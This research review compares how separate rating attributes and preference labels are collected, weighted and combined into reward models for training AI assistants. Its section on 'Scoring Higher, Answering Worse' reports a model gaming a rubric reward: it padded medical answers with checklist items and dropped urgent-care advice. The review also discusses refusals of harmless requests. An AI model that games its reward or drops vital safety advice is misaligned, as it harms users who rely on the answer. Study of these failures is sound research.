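*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) audited 12 newer models from four companies by having them score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on five criteria. A good writer may deserve high marks on all five, so a plain correlation between the marks would exaggerate the halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each mark from the essay's quality, the criterion's difficulty and the judge's severity, subtracted the prediction, and correlated what was left. A positive correlation means that a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted on one criterion tends to do the same on the others.

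The correlation averaged 0.264 but ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges, so a developer can't assume that one model's separate scores are as distinct as another's.

Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether the models do worse than people. The models first appeared to have at least as much halo as trained human raters, but the human figures came from different essays with different criteria. When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same two sets of English essays, the models' median correlations were 0.19 and 0.37, while the human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The figures also depend heavily on the statistical model used. When Sunkavalli analysed the same human raters without the AI models, their correlations were 0.00 to 0.26.

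The audit also tested whether using a separate request for each criterion would help. Across six cheaper models and 125 essays, this lowered the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six models. The result supports marking rubric criteria one at a time, as Rao and Callison-Burch did in their main tests. But scores can become more distinct without becoming more accurate. In the same audit, most judges gave very consistent scores when they marked an essay again, yet averaging repeated scores did not make them as accurate as a second trained human's.

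These findings all concern student essays, where good grammar and good argument may go together more often than style and truth do in an assistant's answers. A halo effect would do the most damage when an answer is fluent but completely false.

### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would have several groups of raters judge the same unfiltered set of answers. One group would give only an overall preference, other groups would each judge a single attribute, and another would fill in the whole form. Each format would get the same amount of paid time. The researchers would report chance-corrected agreement and how much the scores varied, so that an attribute like coherence didn't look unreliable just because all the answers were coherent.

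If correctness and helpfulness still correlated strongly when different people judged them, the correlation could not be due to a halo effect within one rater. To find out whether correctness determines helpfulness, the researchers would also need pairs of answers that differ in only one quality. In the wool example, they could replace the advice about bleach with safe advice of the same length. Helpfulness scores should then rise, but if coherence scores rose too, that would be a halo effect. They could also make the bleach answer sound more confident and see whether its correctness score rose.

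*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) includes an overall preference and separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness for the same pairs of answers. Researchers could use it to test whether raters disagree about the overall preference mainly when helpfulness and harmlessness favor different answers. They could not use it to test whether raters notice errors, because that requires answers with known mistakes and raters with enough knowledge and time to find them.

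## How should separate scores be combined?

Even if raters scored every quality reliably and independently, a developer would still need a rule for turning the scores into one reward. The usual rule is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + w_K·s_K

Here s_k is an answer's score on attribute k, and w_k is that attribute's weight. To train assistants with HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used

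goodness = 0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence

and gave complexity and verbosity no weight. They chose these numbers because they best separated the better answers from the worse ones on RewardBench's prompts.

### What a weighted sum assumes

Suppose two answers get these ratings:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | HelpSteer2 formula | Equal weights | Helpfulness alone |
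|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6.0 | 10 | 4 |
| Answer B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6.5 | 10 | 3 |

B scores higher under the HelpSteer2 formula, A scores higher on helpfulness alone, and equal weights produce a tie. NVIDIA used two of these rules in one series of training runs. In the first round of DPO, the chosen answer was the one with the higher helpfulness rating. In the next round, the reward model scored ten new answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest goodness scores formed the pair. The first round would have taught the assistant to prefer A, and the second to prefer B.

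The weights given to separate scores matter most when attributes conflict, which is also when separate labels are most useful. Such conflicts must be rare between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, where the two scores have a correlation of 0.943. When two scores are that strongly correlated, any positive weights on them produce nearly the same ranking of answers.

A weighted sum assumes that a gain on one attribute is worth the same whatever the other scores are. In NVIDIA's formula, full marks for coherence add 1.8 points whether the advice is right or wrong. But clear instructions for bleaching a wool jumper are worse than muddled ones, because the user is more likely to follow the clear ones and ruin the jumper. The formula also treats one extra point of correctness as making up for a loss of about 1.8 points of coherence, whether that point takes the answer from useless to mostly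 wrong or from nearly right to entirely right.

Changing the weights cannot remove this assumption. A developer who rejects it needs a different kind of rule, such as the geometric mean in Sparrow's reranking formula, where one very low score pulls down the whole result.

### Letting overall preferences set the weights

A developer can also estimate the weights from overall preferences. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

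P(A preferred) = σ( Σ_k w_k · ( s_k(A) − s_k(B) ) )

For the two answers above, the differences are +1, −2 and +1. A rater's preference for B is evidence that twice the weight of correctness exceeds the combined weights of helpfulness and coherence, while a preference for A is evidence of the opposite. With enough comparisons, the developer can find the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable.

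*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a linear reward of this kind to scores on rubric items. The full rubric has 329 items, but many describe behaviour that rarely or never came up in the experiments, so the comparisons gave little information about those items' weights. The model being trained both scored the items and ranked the answers, so the fitted weights describe that model's priorities, which may not match people's.

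Fixed weights are also too rigid for an assistant that handles many kinds of request. Safety matters a great deal when a user asks about explosives and hardly at all when the user wants help with algebra. The reward model with 19 attributes from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, called ArmoRM, addresses this by calculating new weights for each prompt:

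1. A linear layer predicts the 19 attribute scores from the internal representation of the prompt and answer in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The scores come from eight datasets.
2. A small neural network, called the gating network, reads the representation of the prompt alone. It outputs 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1.
3. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, after a correction for verbosity.

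Wang and colleagues trained the gating network with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten datasets of preference pairs, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The answer isn't part of the network's input, so two answers to the same prompt get the same weights. For any one prompt, the rule is still a weighted sum and still relies on the assumption that strengths can offset failures.

The correction is needed because most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, and a sum with no negative weights would inherit that bias. ArmoRM replaces each score r_i with

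r_i′ = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity

where λ_i is the number that makes the correlation between r_i′ and verbosity zero across UltraFeedback's answers. The researchers used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. With the ordinary correlation there is a simple formula, in which λ_i is the correlation multiplied by the spread of r_i and divided by the spread of verbosity.

Suppose helpfulness and verbosity have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, so that λ is 0.5. An answer that scores 4 on both drops to 2, while one that scores 3 on helpfulness and 1 on verbosity drops to 2.5 and so ranks higher. The size of the penalty depends heavily on the reference data. On HelpSteer2's human ratings, where the correlation is only 0.06, the same formula would give a λ of about 0.1. If longer answers in the reference data really were more helpful, the correction also removes some of the credit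 they deserved.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry reward model it was built from. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 model, which has more than 40 times as many parameters as ArmoRM, scored 89.3. ArmoRM improved most over the Bradley-Terry model on difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4). But Wang and colleagues didn't test the same 19 scores with fixed weights, so the improvement could come from the scores, the gating network or the verbosity correction.

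### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI learned its weights for combining scores from rankings based on a written policy. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trace this choice to a problem with human rankings. Some raters favoured answers that gave users who mentioned self-harm the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help people in other countries. Correcting such a habit often means collecting new labels.

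OpenAI's policy assigns each request one of three responses, namely a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal or compliance. The researchers broke the policy down into simple statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer. The total reward is

total reward = helpfulness reward + Σ_i w_i · φ_i

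where the helpfulness reward comes from an ordinary preference reward model, and φ_i is one of these probabilities or a combination of several. For example, the probability that an answer is an ideal refusal depends on the product of the probabilities that it refuses, apologises and so on. A product can reflect conditions that must hold together, so this rule isn't a plain weighted sum of the individual statements.

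To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write answers of known quality. For a request that the assistant should refuse, a set might contain one perfect refusal, two with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one answer with the forbidden content. The policy determines their order, so nobody has to compare them. The researchers looked for weights that gave better answers a higher total reward.

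Suppose the helpfulness reward is 3 for the forbidden content, 1.2 for a judgmental refusal and 1 for a polite one. For the polite refusal to get the highest total, its rule-based score must be more than 2 points above that of the forbidden content and more than 0.2 above that of the judgmental refusal. Fitting the weights to the total accounts for how much higher the helpfulness reward is for the worse answers. Sparrow's formula put its two parts on a common scale, but had no step to check that their sum ranked answers correctly.

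The resulting assistant scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety feedback and 95.8 for one trained on helpfulness alone. Most of the advantage over human feedback came from refusing fewer harmless requests. But the method depends on a capable grader. On the researchers' hand-labeled examples, the largest model judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 43.8%.

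Learning the weights reintroduces overall judgment. ArmoRM's gating network learns from verdicts on whole answers, so if raters prefer confident answers with errors, it can learn to give correctness less weight. Mu and colleagues replace raters' verdicts with a ranking that the policy's writers chose. In both systems, the separate scores are still useful because a developer can inspect and change the weights. But the weights don't provide an independent standard for settling disagreements between raters.

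### Weights without preference labels

In *ENCORE* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues try to avoid fitting weights at all. They had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rate answers on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. They then calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings:

H = −Σ_z p(z) · log p(z)

where p(z) is the share of answers with rating z. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly. Across the ten rules, higher entropy went with lower accuracy at picking the answer that people had preferred. The correlation was −0.84 on Anthropic's comparisons and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF. ENCORE therefore gives rule k a weight proportional to exp(−H_k / 2).

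If one rule's ratings are spread evenly over five levels, its entropy is 1.61. If another rule gives 90% of answers one rating and 10% another, its entropy is 0.33 and it gets about 1.9 times the weight. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions for reward models built on two versions of Llama:

| How the ten scores were weighted | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at random | 76.4% | 78.1% |
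| Random weights | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Equal weights | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Gating network like ArmoRM's | 86.0% | not reported |
| Entropy weights | 88.5% | 83.1% |

With Llama 3.1, most of the lead over equal weights came from one of the five tests, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

The result is more convincing than the explanation for it. Li and colleagues argue that a rule with evenly spread ratings is close to random guessing. But a rule that sorted answers perfectly into five equal groups would have the same maximum entropy as random guessing, while a rule that gave every answer full marks would have zero entropy and get the largest weight. Their theorem shows that training gives little weight to a rule that doesn't rate the right answer higher, which isn't the same as a rule with evenly spread ratings. The pattern may hold for safety rules because violations are rare, so a good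 rule gives most answers the same rating. Assuming that it also holds for helpfulness or style would be risky.

### Why equal weights often do well

In the ENCORE experiment, random weights came within 1.3 points of equal weights on one model and beat them on the other. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) had already shown that the exact weights often matter less than people expect. Dawes, a psychologist, tried to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate 111 graduate students who had spent some time on the course, using a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college.

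| Prediction based on | Correlation with the professors' later ratings |
|---|---|
| The admissions committee's ratings | 0.19 |
| Weights fitted to half the students, tested on the others | 0.38 |
| Equal weights on standardised scores | 0.48 |

The committee's figure covers only 23 students, because its rating scale had changed over the years. But Dawes reports that he found no case in the literature where expert judgment beat a fitted formula using the same information. In one study, doctors described biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula based on the features they had described did.

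Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what information to consider but bad at combining it. This favours asking raters for separate scores and combining them with a formula. Dawes also offers some support for learning the formula's weights from raters' verdicts. Psychologists had found that a linear model of an expert's own judgments usually predicted outcomes better than the expert did, probably because the model applied the same weights every time.

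Weights fitted to a small sample can do worse than equal weights because they pick up chance patterns. Dawes puts the minimum at 15 to 20 observations per predictor. By that standard, 19 fixed weights would need about 380 comparisons, which any large preference dataset can supply. The 329 items in *From Constitutions to Control* would need more than 6,000, and a rubric written for a single prompt usually comes with no comparisons. Equal weights are a sensible choice for such rubrics, and in Gunjal's experiments removing the importance labels slightly improved the results.

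Equal weights work only when the scores are on comparable scales and a higher score is better whatever the other scores are. Correctness meets the second condition fairly well. Verbosity doesn't, because an answer can be too short or too long. Coherence doesn't either if clear bad advice is worse than muddled bad advice.

Assistants also differ from Dawes's examples because doctors' predictions of survival can be checked against what happened to the patients, whereas nobody can look up how good a poem or an answer about grief was. If the developer wants to match what raters prefer, the formula has to predict the raters' overall preferences, so it can't be more accurate than those preferences.

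### Letting the user choose

Users can disagree about weights without any of them being wrong. One may want a thorough answer while another wants a short one, and a reward model trained on both learns something in between. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, let each user set the weights in a method called Directional Preference Alignment. The reward for a user with weights v₁ and v₂ is

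reward = v₁ · helpfulness + v₂ · verbosity, where v₁² + v₂² = 1

The condition on the right makes the weights a direction. Doubling both would not change which answer scores higher, so only their ratio matters.

Suppose one answer scores 80 for helpfulness and 70 for verbosity, and another scores 70 and 40. A user who cares only about helpfulness has the direction (1, 0) and prefers the first answer, by 80 to 70. A user who also dislikes verbosity might have the direction (0.8, −0.6). The combined scores are then 22 and 32, so this user prefers the second answer.

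To train the assistant, the researchers sampled five directions for each prompt and generated 16 answers for each direction. They kept the answer with the highest reward in that direction and fine-tuned the model on it, with the direction's weights written into the model's instructions. They did this for four rounds, starting from Mistral-7B. A direction requires only the best available compromise, whereas SteerLM has the user request particular levels, which may be impossible to reach together. For example, a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* can't be both very helpful and extremely short.

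The researchers' own reward model rated the assistant as more helpful at a given level of verbosity than assistants trained with SteerLM or DPO. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, the assistant still did better than the SteerLM one but only about as well as the DPO one. Some of the improvement therefore came from fitting that particular reward model.

The method suits preferences about length, where the user bears the consequences. It's less suitable for harm to other people, since a user who wants dangerous instructions could give safety no weight. A developer would have to keep the safety weight fixed or replace it with a limit.

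### When easy points make up for a serious failure

A weighted sum lets strong performance on some criteria make up for failure on another, and reinforcement learning can exploit this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the effect on medical advice by training Qwen3-4B on rubrics, with a weighted sum as the reward. It measured "coverage", the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. It also measured "appropriateness", the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

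Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model's answer was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Two AI judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, the first in 66% of pairs and the second in 94%.

The researchers could see the cause before any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measuring how the reward changed. Mentioning one more checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore gain reward by leaving out the most important advice and mentioning another checklist item.

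Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups. A group earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

group score = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_m

reward = Σ (group weight · group score) / Σ (group weight)

Each q is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. Every group also has a failure clause, which cancels the credit if the answer does something like delaying urgent care.

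Suppose a group contains three equally weighted criteria: advising fluids, suggesting a thermometer, and telling the parent when to seek urgent care. The policy meets them independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. In a weighted sum, the same small increase in any of these probabilities raises the expected reward by the same amount. With the group rule, the benefit of raising one probability is proportional to the product of the other two. That product is 0.81 for the advice on urgent care and 0.09 for the advice on fluids, so the same small increase raises the expected reward nine times as much for urgent care as for fluids.

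| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score from a judge that reads the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
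| ProRubric with all criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that the combination rule caused part of the damage. Requiring answers to meet every criterion wasn't essential, though, since partial credit worked about as well. So did asking the judge to weigh the criteria and give one score for the whole list. None of these alternatives gives a criterion a fixed reward by itself.

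Stricter rules can also leave the policy with less to learn from. When the researchers put all the criteria in one group, the answers within about two thirds of the sampled sets all received the same reward. GRPO relies on reward differences within a set, so the policy learned nothing from those prompts.

None of the trained models in the table matched the untrained one on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up its group scores, and its answers still grew from about 3,000 to 9,800 characters. Plain fine-tuning on example answers released with the rubrics did much better, reaching 66.3 for appropriateness with similar coverage. However, it lowered accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions. A good combination rule may therefore matter less than good examples, at least for a small model in one field.

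The effect also varied by subject. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing. One possibility is that extra material fits more easily into a story than into urgent medical advice. In science, grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

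### Essential criteria as a gate

A developer may want some criteria to be compulsory and the rest to remain negotiable. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, label each criterion essential or additional and calculate

reward = gate · format check · Σ_k w_k · s_k

Each score s_k lies between 0 and 1. The gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. The format check is 0 for faults such as endless repetition.

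In the earlier sodium bicarbonate example, the answer that recommended the wrong dose, 400 mEq, scored 0.72 because it explained the risks, while the answer with the right dose scored 0.56. The dose is essential, so the gate would reduce the first answer's reward to 0 and leave the second's at 0.56.

A gate makes the judge's mistakes more serious. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained was right about 95% of the criteria. If its errors were independent and equally common on every criterion, it would fail a perfect answer on at least one of five essential criteria 23% of the time. One such error would remove only part of the answer's reward in a weighted sum, but all of it with a gate.

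Before applying the gate, the researchers also stretch each criterion's scores within the group of sampled answers, so that small differences have more effect. Suppose every answer scores between 0.92 and 0.99 on two essential criteria, and the threshold for a good score is 0.5. Stretching moves the lowest score to 0.5 and the highest to 1. An answer slightly below the best on both criteria then has two partial scores, so the gate gives it zero. It fails because other answers in the group scored slightly higher, even though its original scores were excellent.

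Yu and colleagues took a model that answers questions about images and trained it separately on three datasets. With the gated rubric as the reward, its average scores over 15 benchmarks were 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 when the reward checked only the final answer. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5. These experiments support rubrics that mix program checks with AI judgments, but they don't compare the gate with an ordinary weighted sum of the same scores.

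### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

An attribute's influence on the total score depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary. In NVIDIA's formula, coherence has more than half the weight of correctness. But the human coherence ratings in HelpSteer2 have a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 1.27 for correctness, so a typical difference in coherence changes the total less than a third as much as a typical difference in correctness.

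*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem with AI judges. Its judge scores each criterion with the same formula as NVIDIA's RLBFF, log P(Yes) − log P(No). The "gain" of a criterion is the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. If a criterion has weight w_k and gain Δ_k, meeting it adds w_k · Δ_k to the expected reward.

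With Mistral-7B as the judge, the average gain was 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. Even with equal weights, a criterion one standard deviation above the average would therefore count about 2.5 times as much as one a standard deviation below it. Yes-or-no marks don't solve this problem. If the judge's marks are unrelated to whether answers actually meet a criterion, the gain is close to zero and the criterion has almost no useful influence, whatever its weight.

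Suppose answer I meets the second and third of three criteria, and answer J meets only the first:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer I | −10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Answer J | 20 | −5 | −5 | 3.33 | −1.67 |

The gains are 30, 10 and 10. Answer J has the higher average although it meets fewer criteria. Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the researchers used the true labels to rescale. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors on that criterion.

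Fan and colleagues limit the extreme scores instead. They pool the scores of all the answers to a prompt, divide them into a low and a high cluster, and take the median of each. They then raise any score below the low median to that median, and lower any score above the high median to that one. In the example, the medians are −5 and 5. Clipping changes answer I's −10 to −5 and answer J's 20 to 5, which moves answer I ahead.

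On the same data, clipping raised the share of correctly ranked groups from 75.3% to 77.2%. Replacing Mistral-7B with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, helped more, raising the share to 84.9% without clipping. With that judge, clipping did slightly worse than the raw scores on one test set (81.0% against 81.6%), so the best rule for combining scores depended partly on the judge.

Clipping had a clearer benefit in training. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.8 after training on the raw average and 52.2 after training on the clipped average. The results varied by less than half a point across three runs. This is strong evidence that extreme scores can distort a reward, though it comes from one small model and one judge.

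Fan and colleagues also tested importance weights supplied with one dataset. Compared with equal weights, these lowered the share of correctly ranked groups in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. But the "correct" ranking was based on the number of criteria each answer met, so missing a vital criterion counted the same as missing a minor one. The test therefore favours equal weights by design and can't show whether the importance weights reflected what users need.

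### What would show that one rule is better

Researchers could test the assumption behind weighted sums by writing four versions of the short answer about the wool jumper. Each would either give safe advice or recommend bleach, in clear or muddled wording, and people who know about wool would compare them. If these people preferred clear wording for the safe advice but muddled wording for the bleach advice, no fixed weights on correctness and coherence could reproduce their choices. Repeating this with many prompts would show how often the assumption fails badly enough to matter.

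To compare rules, researchers would need to train copies of the same policy on the same separate scores and change only how those scores are combined into a reward. They should compare equal weights, weights fitted to preferences, grouped criteria and a gate. They should also train a copy on a single overall score from the same judge, to test whether combining separate scores works any better. They would need to tune the KL penalty for each rule and train with each rule several times. They would also have to fit any weights on prompts not used for testing, which NVIDIA did not do when it chose its weights on RewardBench.

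The most informative prompts would be those where the rules prefer different answers, like answers A and B above. The final judgment would have to come from a source that none of the rewards used, such as physicians reading medical advice without knowing which model wrote it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest, but it used AI judges to apply physicians' criteria. Repeating the comparison with stronger and weaker judges would show whether a rule combines the scores better or only compensates for one judge's errors.

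## Which labels train better reward models and assistants?

Label formats are hard to compare by their results because most datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and raters. Reward models trained on NVIDIA's first two HelpSteer datasets scored nearly 23 points apart on RewardBench, even though both datasets used the same five attributes. Isolating the effect of the format requires collecting both kinds of label for the same answers.

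### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest to such a test. NVIDIA's annotators rated both answers to each prompt on the five HelpSteer attributes before choosing between them on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". Under the guidelines, they were to put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter answer if everything else was equal. After filtering, the team had 7,118 pairs with a clear winner.

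The two kinds of label mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference score and the difference between the two helpfulness scores. But in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators consistently preferred one answer, so the comparisons contain some information that the ratings don't.

Annotators' agreement on the preferences (weighted kappa) rose from 0.489 to 0.878 once outlying votes, strongly disputed pairs and the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero were removed. The published helpfulness ratings have a kappa of 0.791, but they still include close calls, so the figures don't show that comparisons are more reliable than ratings.

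The team then trained reward models on each kind of label, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

| Training labels | RewardBench | Chat-Hard part | Reasoning part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 | 95.1 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| Comparisons, standard Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
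| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with the scaled loss | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |

These results bear on whether to train on several attributes or one overall score, and on the separate question of whether to train on ratings or comparisons.

The first two rows compare several attributes with one score, since both models learned from ratings of the same answers. The five-attribute model scored 0.6 points lower, even though it had the considerable advantage that the team chose the weights for combining its outputs by how well they did on RewardBench itself. The team tried weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives about four million combinations, including one that uses only the helpfulness output.

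The extra attributes therefore didn't help the model pick the better answer overall. HelpSteer2 may be a poor dataset for detecting a benefit, though, because its helpfulness score is already an overall rating and correlates at 0.943 with correctness. A developer who wants to control verbosity still needs the verbosity scores, whether or not they improve RewardBench results.

The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0, and the best trained on comparisons scored 92.7. Comparisons trailed ratings by 1.5 points when training used the standard loss, which ignores how strongly annotators preferred an answer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels.

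### Using the strength of a preference

The scaled loss multiplies the standard one by the strength of the preference:

scaled loss = −m · log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". An older alternative, the margin loss, puts the strength inside the formula:

margin loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

Suppose annotators found the long wool answer much better than the one with bleach, and the reward model already scores it 1 point higher. The standard loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. The margin loss is high because it pushes for a gap of more than 3 points, even though the model has ranked the answers correctly. The scaled loss has the same effect as including the pair three times in the training data and doesn't specify how large the gap should be.

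The scaling matters most when labels conflict. Suppose annotators slightly prefer the short answer in one pair and much prefer the long answer in another, and the reward model can't tell the two pairs apart. The standard loss would give the answers equal scores. The scaled loss would score the long answer about 1.1 points higher, which corresponds to a 75% probability that it is preferred. Giving the stronger preference more weight makes sense if raters make fewer mistakes about large differences than about small ones, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues expect.

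The scaled loss raised the RewardBench score by 1.2 points, while the margin loss didn't raise it. Using preference strength may not help as much elsewhere. *ResponseRank* (2025) used raters' stated preference strength in a different training method, on a different dataset, and gained only 0.6 points on RewardBench, which was not statistically significant. One suggested reason is that raters' reports of preference strength are noisy.

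### Do the two formats complement each other?

The best model was trained on helpfulness ratings first and comparisons second. It scored 93.7, while the model trained only on ratings scored 93.0. The extra round of training could have caused the gain, so the team also ran the second round on comparisons made from the helpfulness ratings. That model scored 92.9, about the same as with ratings alone. This is the project's best evidence that real comparisons add something to ratings.

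Reversing the order didn't work. A model trained on comparisons first and helpfulness ratings second scored 92.2. The best comparison model gave scores between about −35 and 5, so a model that starts from such scores has to change them a lot to predict ratings from 0 to 4.

The team got from 93.7 to 94.1 by moving the model's weights further in the direction the second round had moved them. It tried nearly 30 step sizes, so some of that gain may be luck.

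Annotators had also written reasons for their preferences, but these were less useful. A model trained to write a justification and then choose an answer scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for one trained only to name the better answer. The reasons were free-form and covered fewer than 7,000 pairs, so a larger or more structured collection might do better.

### How much the small gaps mean

The 0.3-point gap between ratings and comparisons is about nine of RewardBench's 2,985 items. If two equally good models gave different verdicts on 100 items, one would beat the other by ten or more items over a third of the time. The team also used RewardBench scores to choose between saved versions of each model, which makes such a small gap even harder to interpret.

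Other choices changed the score more than the label format did. The combined model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when the team kept the strongly disputed pairs, and to 92.3 when it also kept the outlying votes. Removing 42 training prompts that shared a seven-word phrase with a RewardBench prompt lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3. A developer with a fixed budget would probably gain more from cleaning the labels than from changing their format.

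The experiment also can't show how well comparisons work by themselves, because annotators had already scored both answers on five attributes. Scoring may have helped them notice more errors, or led them to choose whichever answer they had just scored higher. NVIDIA dropped the attribute form for HelpSteer3-Preference, but also changed the prompts, answers and annotators.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues later called RewardBench too easy for the best models and pointed to flaws in its items. One flaw affects comparisons between kinds of label, because GPT-4 supplied the "correct" verdict for some of the difficult chat items. Skywork, a rival to the model that scored 94.1, had probably learned from GPT-4's judgments. The 94.1 model came within about 2 points of Skywork on the chat items that people had judged, but trailed it by 11 to 19 points on those that GPT-4 had judged. A developer who relied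 on the overall average could mistake similarity to GPT-4 for better labels.

The model that scored 94.1 got 70.7% on RM-Bench. When the wrong answer was longer or more neatly formatted than the right one, its accuracy was 48.0%, slightly worse than guessing. Training on both ratings and comparisons had not stopped it from rewarding style. But this isn't evidence against separate attribute scores, because the model never used the verbosity ratings.

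A newer experiment also found little difference between the formats. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version learned from the 569,000 answers used to train ArmoRM, which are rated on up to 19 attributes, and the other from 273,000 preference pairs. Across five benchmarks, the attribute version averaged 66.2 and the preference version 65.8. When the researchers halved the attribute data, the attribute version's average fell to 65.1, just below the preference version's.

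The fairer comparison depends on what the developer has to pay for. The 273,000 pairs contain 546,000 answers, so the full attribute collection covered about as many answers, while the halved one had about as many labeled items as there were pairs. The prompts and raters also differed. Both versions trained only a small network on top of an existing preference reward model's internal representations, so even the attribute version relied on features learned from preferences.

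### What the labels do to the assistant

NVIDIA found a larger difference when it used its labels to train assistants. It trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with DPO, once on the real comparisons and once on comparisons made from the helpfulness ratings. It used prompts and answers from the same dataset for both, and searched the same training settings.

| Training | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
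|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO on comparisons made from ratings | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| DPO on real comparisons | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |

The gaps of 7.8 points on AlpacaEval and 5.1 on Arena Hard are too large to be just sampling error, so a developer who plans to use DPO has good reason to ask raters to compare answers directly. The gaps don't show that ratings are worse in general, because DPO can use ratings only after they are converted to preferences, which discards their size. On Arena Hard, neither DPO model beat the starting model.

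Comparisons also led to a higher Arena Hard score than ratings in a second test with PPO, 58.6 to 49.3. But this test was less well matched, because the reward model for the ratings started from an older Llama model and only the reward model for the comparisons had learned from both kinds of label.

The training algorithm made a much bigger difference than either change of labels. With the same reward model and prompts, the score rose from 58.6 with PPO to 85.0 with REINFORCE, which here compared each sampled answer's reward with the average reward of three other answers to the same prompt. The assistant trained with REINFORCE also wrote longer answers, averaging about 2,200 characters instead of 1,840. A small advantage for one label format under one algorithm might disappear under another.

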